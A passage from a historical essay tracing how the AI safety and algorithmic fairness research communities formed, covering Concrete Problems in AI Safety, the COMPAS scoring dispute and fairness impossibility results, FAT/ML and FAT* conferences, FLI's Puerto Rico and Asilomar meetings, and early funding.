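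These problems partly matched the ones MIRI had proposed. Soon after *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI announced another agenda, closer to machine learning, and published a comparison of all three. It described the 2014 agenda as starting with the least understood long-term problems, and *Concrete Problems* as starting with those most applicable to existing systems. MIRI matched side effects with its own work on measuring impact, and scalable oversight with what it called informed oversight. It found nothing in *Concrete Problems* that corresponded to decision theory, logical uncertainty or the question of how a system can reason about a cleverer successor, and neither of its own agendas had an equivalent for safe exploration. It called some of the matches very rough. Still, the lists had begun to converge as MIRI moved towards machine learning. It planned to spend about half its research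 time on the newer agenda, and had already removed "superintelligence" from the title of the old one.

### How the five problems fare against real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. They conclude that the vocabulary describes part of what goes wrong when people use AI systems but misses much of the rest. Their workshop paper went online in 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020.

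For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, they "rarely did so". The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture.

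The other car was a Tesla driving on Autopilot, which crashed in Florida on 7 May 2016, about six weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out. The system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the driver died. He could have taken over at any time, so the car had the kind of interruption mechanism that safety researchers ask for. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the main causes, because the system didn't keep drivers engaged and this driver hadn't understood its limits. Raji and Dobbe stress that in both crashes people did not effectively use a safety feature they had.

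Raji and Dobbe discuss the Netflix Prize as an example of side effects. The contest was meant to improve the company's film recommendations, but it exposed subscribers' private records. Subscribers sued, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if American law did not protect video records unusually well. They also include harms that arise before a system makes any decisions, such as poorly paid workers labelling disturbing images, or facial recognition developers collecting millions of faces. These harms are hard to call unexpected, because developers know that such systems need labels and faces.

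Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson drew its advice from guidelines and journal articles, and the advice was often too general to be useful. They also describe a cancer drug that American regulators approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. This example is weaker than the crashes. They write that the programme shut down "as a result", but the article they cite for its end is from 2017, before the drug was approved. By their own account, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, which makes it more a failed product than an accident.

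Part of the critique can be answered within the accident framing. The Tesla's mistake about the truck looks like a failure of perception in unfamiliar conditions, which is an example of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that solutions to side effects would not replace extensive testing, and they recognized that human oversight fails when a system acts too often or too fast for people to judge. But they assumed that the overseer would be paying attention. Their definition of an accident could be extended to cover bored operators and negligent managers without changing its basic idea, since those also lead to results the designer did not intend.

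Netflix is a harder case for *Concrete Problems*, because the company got the accurate recommendations it wanted. Amodei and colleagues recognised that side effects matter because they hurt other people, and they hoped that systems could learn to respect everyone's interests. Such systems would help a designer who wants to avoid harm but doesn't know how, but they wouldn't stop a company that knowingly accepts the harm, because the company also chooses the objective. The paper lists privacy, fairness and misuse as related problems for other researchers, so its omissions partly reflect a division of labour. Raji and Dobbe's objection applies most strongly to readers who treat the five problems as the whole of AI safety.

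Later surveys widened the list of problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain AI safety, but it also says that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and systemic effects.

### Fairness before COMPAS

Fairness researchers had been working on a different kind of definition since at least 2011. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. In their formulation a classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a separate measure gives the distance between any two people for the task in question. The classifier is fair if the difference between two people's probabilities is never larger than the distance between the people:

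D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) stands for the probabilities that person x receives, D for the difference between two sets of probabilities, and d for the distance between two people. If two patients are 0.1 apart in medical need, their chances of treatment may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues objected to relying on statistical parity, which requires each group to receive an outcome at the same rate. Suppose a hospital treats 10 per cent of its city patients and 10 per cent of its rural patients, but chooses the sickest city patients and selects rural patients by lottery. This satisfies statistical parity, even though a dying rural patient may lose her place to one with a mild complaint. Individual fairness forbids the lottery when it gives city and rural patients with the same needs different chances of treatment. It also leads to parity between groups if the groups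 are similar enough by the chosen measure of distance.

Choosing that measure is difficult. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that someone has to define similarity explicitly, and that a definition that suits one context may not suit another. A hospital that measured need by days in bed would count two patients with short stays as similar, even if one had recovered and the other had left because they could not afford to miss work. Giving both the same care would then satisfy the formula, even though the second patient might need more.

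Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful discrimination if it burdens one group much more than others without sufficient justification. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 *California Law Review* article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, applied the term to data-driven decisions. Computer scientists soon cited the article in papers about a score that American courts were already using.

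### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that Northpointe sold to American courts and prisons. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The scores drew on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of 23 May 2016, reported that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores. As US Attorney General, Eric Holder had asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study bias in such tools, but the commission was not doing so.

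ProPublica therefore did its own analysis and explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists requested the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. They thought they had enough information on 7,214 people to compare prediction and outcome. The rates below come from their counts.

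| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Score of medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. When the journalists counted only "high" scores as predictions, the first ratio rose to about three to one. Among people with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, they found Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score.

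Northpointe relied on the third row. ProPublica summarised the company's reply as saying that COMPAS was informative because it did better than a coin toss, and unbiased because it was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. A judge could interpret a higher-risk score in nearly the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of judges, the product's customers, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

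### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using the same counts to answer different questions. Whether a better score could have satisfied both is a mathematical matter, and Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, addressed it a few months later. The argument needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
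- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as higher risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Call this number T. Since T is the share PPV of everyone flagged, the total number of flags is T/PPV, and the number of wrong flags is T/PPV − T, or T × (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend:

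FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 400 of them. Since 80 per cent of all flags are right, another 100 flags are wrong. Those 100 are among the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. In a group with a base rate of 20 per cent, 200 people reoffend, the score flags 160 of them, and another 40 flags are wrong. Those 40 are among the 800 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 5 per cent. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the score is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard and misses the same share of reoffenders.

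The designer could equalise the false positive rates at 20 per cent by flagging more people in the group with the lower base rate. That group would have 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so only half its flags would be right, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. No score can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups unless the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

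The formula also shows that Northpointe could fairly attribute much of ProPublica's gap, but not all of it, to the difference in base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.63 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its flags were slightly more accurate for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85.

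Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dealt with the scores themselves, without a cut-off between low and high. Suppose that a score is calibrated, so that in each group 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score in the group must then equal its base rate. If reoffenders have an average score of a and everyone else has an average of b, it follows that

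p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, or b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0. Real groups usually differ in their base rates and real scores are imperfect, so a calibrated score will give reoffenders or non-reoffenders in one group a higher average score than those in the other.

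Neither result shows which measure a court should prefer, and both take the base rates as given. COMPAS's base rates are based on arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. ProPublica quotes a Canadian study of another score that raises the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of true reoffending. If so, a higher PPV for Black defendants might partly reflect more policing.

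ProPublica's base rates were also too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It had a larger effect on the figures that Northpointe preferred. If the error rates for all defendants stay the same, the formula implies that the overall PPV falls from 0.61 to about 0.52, meaning that just over half of the flagged defendants reoffended.

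### From public worry to research problem

The fear that clever machines would escape control and the suspicion that software was racist had both reached the public before most machine learning researchers worked on either. A researcher could agree that both were serious without knowing what to do about them. In a post of 22 June 2016, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in "real machine learning research". The cleaning robot example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped do this. A student with no opinion about superintelligence could still simulate a room full of vases, move them in every episode, and test whether an agent learned to go round them.

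Fairness became accessible in a similar way. Dwork and colleagues expressed a principle of justice as an inequality, and engineers know how to improve a system's accuracy under that kind of constraint. ProPublica published its counts along with its accusation, so anyone could recalculate the error rates or propose another measure. A statistician could see that two reasonable standards conflicted, and ask whether they had to, without knowing much about Florida's courts. Frickel and Gross would expect this to help, since one of their conditions for a successful movement is that it addresses the concerns of people already in the discipline.

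Their theory makes recruitment plausible, but Olah's post records only an aim. Identifying who changed subject because of these papers would take other evidence. Other researchers did take up the problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark, describes a set of simulated test environments, including one task where the agent must reach its goal without making an irreversible change. It also reports that inverse reward design, a method that treats the designer's reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree. Fairness researchers responded faster. The papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova appeared in September and October 2016, within five months of ProPublica's story, and each cites the other.

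## The workshops and conferences, 2014 to 2018

Two meetings, three weeks apart, brought together many of the people who went on to build the two fields. On 12 December 2014, machine learning researchers held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at one of their main annual conferences, in Montreal. On 2 January 2015, invited guests began arriving in Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of AI, which the organisers made public only afterwards. By February 2018, the Montreal workshop had led to a peer-reviewed conference with its own proceedings. AI safety researchers continued to meet mostly by invitation or in workshops at general machine learning conferences.

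### From FAT/ML to FAT\*

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the Montreal workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), at the conference then called NIPS and now called NeurIPS. Their description of it, which is still online as NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a reply to the White House. At the start of 2014 President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The reviewers concluded that the technology could do harm beyond the loss of privacy, and that decisions based on data could discriminate against people even when nobody intended it. They asked for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Hardt and Barocas took up this request and put four questions to machine learning researchers:

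- How can a classifier be accurate without discriminating, and what would a meaningful formal definition of fairness be?
- How can designers make a classifier powerful and still easy to interpret?
- Will it stay accurate once the public can see what it relies on?
- Is there a practical way to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

The third question is about a form of Goodhart's law. If families learned that long stays moved patients up the hospital's waiting list, some might delay a discharge, and length of stay would then be even less useful to the model as a measure of need.

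These questions were the closest thing fairness research had to MIRI's agenda, which appeared 11 days later. They fill only a few lines and propose no experiments. The workshop was partly a way to find out what the field's problems were. Hardt and Barocas wanted participants to work out which legal and moral issues were at stake, review the solutions computer scientists had offered so far, and look for openings.

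The workshop also introduced people to one another. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, announced it on her blog, mathbabe, in *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014). She was to sit on the closing panel with Rayid Ghani, who ran a fellowship in Chicago on data science for social good, and Foster Provost, who taught computer science and business at New York University (NYU). Afterwards, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, hardly anyone else, as far as she knew, was thinking about them. Dwork and colleagues published *Fairness Through Awareness* also in 2011, so people were working on the topic without all knowing of one another.

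The third FAT/ML workshop took place in New York on 18 November 2016. Nuit Blanche's *Videostream* (2016), a post on a technical blog, gave the schedule and a link to the live broadcast from NYU's law school. The same post criticised a new paper that tried to tell criminals from non-criminals by their photographs, using pictures of non-criminals collected from the web. The blogger thought the classifier was detecting something unrelated to criminality.

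The organisers' idea of who belonged to the community widened a little over these years. *Call for Papers* (2016) addressed "a growing community of researchers and practitioners". In the call for the fifth workshop, in Stockholm, the same sentence also included policymakers (FAT/ML, 2018).

Related workshops had meanwhile appeared in other technical specialties. FAT/REC dealt with recommender systems, and Ethics in NLP with natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT) met at Columbia University on 19 November 2016, the day after FAT/ML, so that people could attend both. One of its organisers explained the difference in *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* (2016), a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre. FAT/ML was for people developing techniques to help designers make systems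 fairer, while DAT was for people analysing existing systems, typically from the outside, as ProPublica had done with COMPAS that spring.

The DAT organisers hoped to start a new community, so they chose a format in which commenters and other participants, rather than the authors, would do most of the talking about each paper. Authors could use the discussion to improve their work before publishing it elsewhere. The programme committee included specialists in internet measurement, privacy, computer systems, human-computer interaction, law and media studies.

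In 2017 the organisers of a new conference, FAT\*, announced that it would bring this family of workshops together. They probably intended the asterisk as a wildcard, which in computing stands for any string of text, so "FAT\*" would match FAT/ML, FAT/REC and any other name beginning with "FAT". In an announcement preserved as the University of Amsterdam's *FAT\* Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, they wrote that the conference built on several years of workshops on machine learning, recommender systems, the web "and other technical disciplines".

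FAT\* met at NYU's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to a press release on the ACM FAccT website, the organisers expected over 450 people, and a committee of 46 researchers had selected 17 papers and six tutorials. Barocas, the general chair, spoke of having established a "vibrant and diverse community" in "a matter of years". The press release exaggerated FAT/ML's age, giving it as over four years when the Montreal workshop had taken place only about three years earlier.

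### Recruiting lawyers and social scientists

The FAT\* organisers wanted people from outside computer science, but disciplines differ in how they publish. Computer scientists usually treat a paper in a conference's proceedings as the final publication. Lawyers and social scientists mostly publish in journals, which may refuse an article that has already appeared elsewhere. The organisers therefore let authors choose whether the proceedings would include the full paper. boyd, a social scientist who announced the conference on a mailing list for internet researchers, called this option "key" for anyone who planned to submit to a journal.

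The organisers also divided submissions into six tracks so that reviewers would know the subject they were judging. Five tracks covered technical work, including theory, statistics, databases, user studies and audits of algorithms. The sixth covered law, policy and social science, and boyd was one of its chairs.

The organisers of ACM FAccT 2018 tried to get the disciplines talking to each other. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave a keynote on what discrimination is and when it is wrong, and Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who had led the work on individual fairness, responded. Some tutorials were headed "Translating to Computer Science". In one, a lawyer from the Legal Aid Society of New York City, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained what happens to people detained before trial. Others were headed "Translating to Social Science", including Arvind Narayanan's "21 Fairness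 Definitions and Their Politics".

The papers were similarly mixed. They included a legal analysis of the right to an explanation, an essay on what political philosophy could teach fairness researchers, and *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial systems classified people's gender. The committee gave one prize to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. It gave another to Chouldechova, whose formula had explained the COMPAS dispute, and three colleagues for their study of a model that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to a child abuse hotline need a closer look.

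Existential risk had no session at FAT\*, but some of its vocabulary appeared there. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who directed a data privacy laboratory, called her keynote "Saving Humanity". In her summary she asked whether humanity was at risk and, if so, how people could control their destiny. Her concern was that unelected technology designers were in effect deciding which laws and historical protections would survive, not that a machine would escape its makers.

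The recruitment worked better for law than for other disciplines. In *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, a message to internet researchers, Ganesh (2019) described FAT\* as primarily a conference of computer science and law. She was on the committee of a new track for the social sciences and humanities at the 2020 conference in Barcelona. She said the organisers had introduced the track in response to critics who thought fairness required more than "a computational tweak". A month or so later she conceded that people in these disciplines might look at earlier papers and feel that the conference wasn't for them. They would also have to submit full papers of 8,000 words instead of abstracts. The Barcelona organisers also set up sessions for critiques of the field itself, called CRAFT, short for "Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency".

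The organisers of FAT\* published the first conference's proceedings through the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2019 they affiliated the conference with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society of computer scientists, and from then on the papers went into the ACM's digital library. At the 2019 conference they also announced that the name would change, and it became FAccT immediately after the Barcelona meeting in January 2020. Presumably this was partly because "fat" is often used as an insult. In a call for the 2021 conference, Raji and Birhane (2020), in *[CFP] ACM FAccT (formerly ACM FAT\*)*, still gave both names so that readers would recognise the conference.

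ACM FAccT's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* now describes FAccT as "a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus". The organisers invite work on whether people should hand a decision to a computing system at all, as well as on technical remedies for bias. In 2014 Hardt and Barocas had asked how to build a fair classifier, but not whether to build one.

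### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks, organised the conference in Puerto Rico, which ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including the three founders of DeepMind as well as Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers wanted a candid discussion, so they admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post from that month, called it unusual that the public heard about the conference only afterwards. Most of the speakers then released their slides.

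The programme had four main sessions of three hours each. One dealt with jobs and wages, and another with how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The third, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", discussed the idea that a system able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than people. The last covered law and ethics, including who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. As an example, the organisers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved.

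Half of the programme was therefore about economics and law, as was much of the research priorities document that came out with the open letter. But the legal questions were about accidents, crime, weapons and finance. No session title or description mentions discrimination, which had been the main subject in Montreal.

The sessions had an unusual mix of people. On the panel about an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky, who had spent 15 years writing about friendly AI outside universities, sat with Shane Legg of DeepMind and a professor from Imperial College London. Earlier speakers included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, and Elon Musk. The organisers left more than two hours free after lunch each day for informal discussion on the beach. Frickel and Gross's theory requires this kind of contact with possible recruits.

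The caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people. Some were students, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who 18 months later co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The short biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that the older name for the subject was still in use. Bostrom's mentions his work on "AI safety", while Benja Fallenstein's describes "mathematical research on Friendly AI".

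None of the Montreal organisers or closing panellists is in the photograph, and nobody in it appears on the FAT\* programme three years later. The comparison is limited because a programme names speakers and session chairs but not the hundreds of people in the audience. Still, the most visible people at one community's meeting were absent from the other's, and this was already true in the first month when both had a meeting to attend.

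FLI circulated an open letter among the guests and published it on 12 January. The four-paragraph letter called for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial, and referred readers to the longer list of priorities by Russell and colleagues. More than 150 people had signed by the time it appeared, and the total eventually passed 8,000. Anyone who agreed with the letter could sign it, which partly made up for the conference's exclusiveness. The signatures are weak evidence of a field, because signing took only a minute and the wording was broad enough that someone could support it without working on safety or even believing in the more distant risks.

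FLI held its second conference on 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) called it a sequel to the "landmark" meeting in Puerto Rico. All three of the centre's founders spoke or sat on panels, and representatives of its sister institutes in Cambridge and Oxford also attended. Over 100 people from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy took part, and they drew up 23 principles for AI research. FLI again published the result as an open letter, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed. A third conference followed in Puerto Rico in January 2019. By then AI safety had a regular meeting of sorts, held every two years, and FLI chose the guests.

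### Safety workshops in 2016

Between FLI's conferences, researchers met in smaller groups to do technical work. In May 2016 ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop at FHI on "The Control Problem in AI". From 27 May to 17 June the two institutes ran a colloquium series at MIRI's office in Berkeley, with 17 talks and four weekend workshops on topics including transparency, robustness and how to specify preferences. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 present on an average day, a third of the number on FAT\*'s programme committee.

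That summer MIRI held two more workshops. One was on machine learning and took up the problem of measuring an agent's impact on its surroundings. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) described the other as a "veterans' workshop" on decision theory "for long-time collaborators and staff". This excluded the newcomers a growing field needs, but it may have been the quickest way to make progress on a difficult subject with few specialists.

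Much of MIRI's research reached other people through online forums. The research news in *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) includes three forum posts, one of them an index of earlier posts on decision theory. The newsletter also mentions a visit to the first "unconference" at OpenAI, then a year-old research company, and a talk by Yudkowsky at an NYU conference on the ethics of AI. Anyone could read the posts online, which made them more open than conferences. But outside readers had no reviewer's judgment to rely on, and universities would probably have given the posts little weight in hiring.

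Other safety researchers preferred to go where machine learning researchers already met. Staff from the Future of Humanity Institute took part in at least four of the large AI conferences in one year, as part of what the institute called a strategy for "deeper integration" with the machine learning community. Steinhardt, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and three others organised a workshop at NIPS 2016 named Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Weller had also been in Puerto Rico. CSER, which co-sponsored the workshop, said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish.

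The workshop had 29 papers, 12 more than the first FAT\*. Workshops usually accept shorter and less finished papers than conferences do, so the difference does not show that AI safety was the larger field. CSER also counted all 29 as "papers in AI safety", although the organisers had used the word "reliable" in the workshop's title. A researcher who submitted a method for handling noisy data might not have considered it AI safety. The broader title probably attracted people whom "safety" would have put off, but it also makes it harder to tell how many of them joined the field.

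### The White House series and AI Now

The American government brought some of these people together in 2016. On 3 May the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced four public workshops on AI, each co-hosted by a university or non-profit. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took the announcement as a sign that the topic had "arrived". The first workshop, on law and governance, met in Seattle on 24 May. Tech Policy Lab (2016), one of the hosts, offered free places to anyone who registered. OSTP also invited written comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016), in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported 161 responses. By then the series had grown to five events.

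The workshop on safety and control took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June. The university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of an autonomous car driving through roadworks on a rainy night. The organisers thought the main limit on using AI was now people's confidence in its safety. They wanted AI researchers to collaborate with the companies that applied AI and with the "assurance community", the engineers who check that aircraft, medical devices and other complex systems are safe enough to use. The workshop mostly used "safety" in the sense long familiar to engineers, and an invitation went round a mailing list for system safety engineers.

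The line-up reflected this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 speakers for the main panels, including people from Uber, a car parts maker, and US military and intelligence research agencies. At a technical workshop the day before, Amodei spoke less than a week after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, and Richard Mallah represented FLI. Mallah, Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell all appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. Anupam Datta, a Carnegie Mellon researcher on one of the main panels, later co-authored a FAT\* paper on discrimination in online personalisation. He seems to be the only Pittsburgh speaker who was also on the first FAT\* programme.

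Nine days later, on 7 July, the series moved to New York for a symposium called AI Now. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group, chaired it. According to AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, 100 experts spent a day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, and a free public programme followed in the evening. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reports that Crawford told the audience the questions were who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and "who is going to face the risks".

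The symposium's full title ended with "in the Near-Term", and Crawford called its subjects "the structural issues of the present". A reader in 2016 would have understood the contrast with the long term. This can be read as mild boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, since the organisers described their topic in a way that left superintelligence to others. The organisers may also just have wanted a subject they could manage in a single evening.

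One government programme thus covered both sets of concerns, but on separate days, in separate cities and with different hosts. OSTP's report, published in October, included both, and each community could find its own concerns there without having to engage with the other's. insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists among the report's themes how to ensure that AI applications are "fair, safe, and governable". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" and singled out a recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. AI Now published its own report on its four near-term subjects.

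The series ended before it could become a regular meeting for both fields. A year after the first AI Now symposium, the organisers said in the introduction to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) that the process had stalled under the new administration and that OSTP was no longer active in AI policy. AI Now continued as an annual event without the White House.

### Open calls and invitations

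The FAT\* organisers issued a public call, so a researcher none of them had heard of could submit a paper and, if the reviewers liked it, speak on the same programme as Dwork. The call still excluded some people. A social worker who had seen a risk score mislead her colleagues for years would know something the conference needed, but she would probably not have written an academic paper about it. The tutorials on detention and hiring let people with practical experience take part without writing a paper. Ganesh's messages suggest that scholars may also not respond to an open call if they expect the reviewers to want a different kind of work.

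Because FLI invited its attendees, it could assemble a group that no call for papers would have produced. Several law professors, the staff of MIRI, Musk and the president of the main AI society had no journal or conference in common. FLI invited eminent professors first and put them on the committee, which made the subject more respectable for everyone else. But organisers can only invite people they know or have heard of. Someone who studied unsafe behaviour in hospital software and had never met anyone from Oxford or Berkeley could not apply.

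Both communities used more than one method. AI Now held a closed day for 100 experts. Carnegie Mellon planned an open call for short papers before its technical workshop, and safety researchers could publish at NIPS through the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In 2016 the NIPS workshop was in much the same position as FAT/ML had been in Montreal. Only the fairness researchers then combined their workshops into a conference of their own.

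One explanation is that CSER wanted to "embed safety in the wider field". If the people who build AI systems must also make them safe, it makes sense to meet them at their own conferences. A separate event might have drawn only those who were already convinced. The fairness researchers had more to gain from leaving NIPS, because they wanted lawyers and social scientists to take part, and few of them attend machine learning conferences.

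The members' careers may explain what each field's meetings looked like as much as their strategy does. FAT\* depended on university researchers, including assistant professors like Barocas, who need peer-reviewed publications to keep their posts. MIRI's staff worked for a non-profit that could judge their work itself. If careers were the cause, the people who joined each field determined the form of its meetings, which then attracted more people like them. It is unclear from the programmes whether the people or the form of meeting came first.

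A conference with proceedings also gives a field a public record of its contributors. Anyone can look up who published at FAT\* in 2018, whereas a list of AI safety researchers from the same year would depend on guest lists, forum posts and the compiler's judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had this difficulty in 2026, when, by their account, AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

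### Conferences for both fields

The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), supported by the main professional societies in AI and in computing, also took place in 2018. Researchers who study AI ethics and AI safety don't quite agree on where it belongs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat it as a conference on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, group it with FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning as "ethics and safety-specific" conferences. The other nine venues they searched are general conferences on machine learning and language processing.

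Roytburg and Miller published their own paper at a newer conference, which the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held for the second time in 2026. They describe the IASEAI community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment", and they recommend shared research programmes and venues to bring the two fields together. The conference is not small, since their paper starts on page 650 of the proceedings. AI safety researchers can publish there under their field's name, though they share the venue with AI ethics researchers.

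Researchers can publish in the same proceedings without working together. If a conference accepts 50 papers on deception by AI systems and 50 on unfair lending, the two groups may go to different sessions and read only the papers on their own topic. The FAT\* organisers had faced a similar problem with lawyers and computer scientists. They dealt with it by having a computer scientist respond to a law professor and by asking each discipline to teach the other.

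## Who funded and employed the researchers

From 2015, one donor, Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the money for AI safety research and published the amounts. Fairness researchers depended more on their employers, mainly universities and technology companies, and there is rarely a public record of which research a salary paid for. Their conference did not release detailed financial accounts until 2023, after critics had accused it of serving the companies whose products its members study.

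### AI safety's main donor

Few records show how the oldest AI safety organisations were funded in their early years. MIRI's predecessor was publishing on friendly AI in 2001, and FHI opened at Oxford in 2005. A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, posted on an online forum in July 2026, lists no grants between 2005 and 2012. Somebody must have paid the staff in those years, and the dataset's compiler warns that the number of events in a period reflects how much the compiler collected, which may differ from how much happened.

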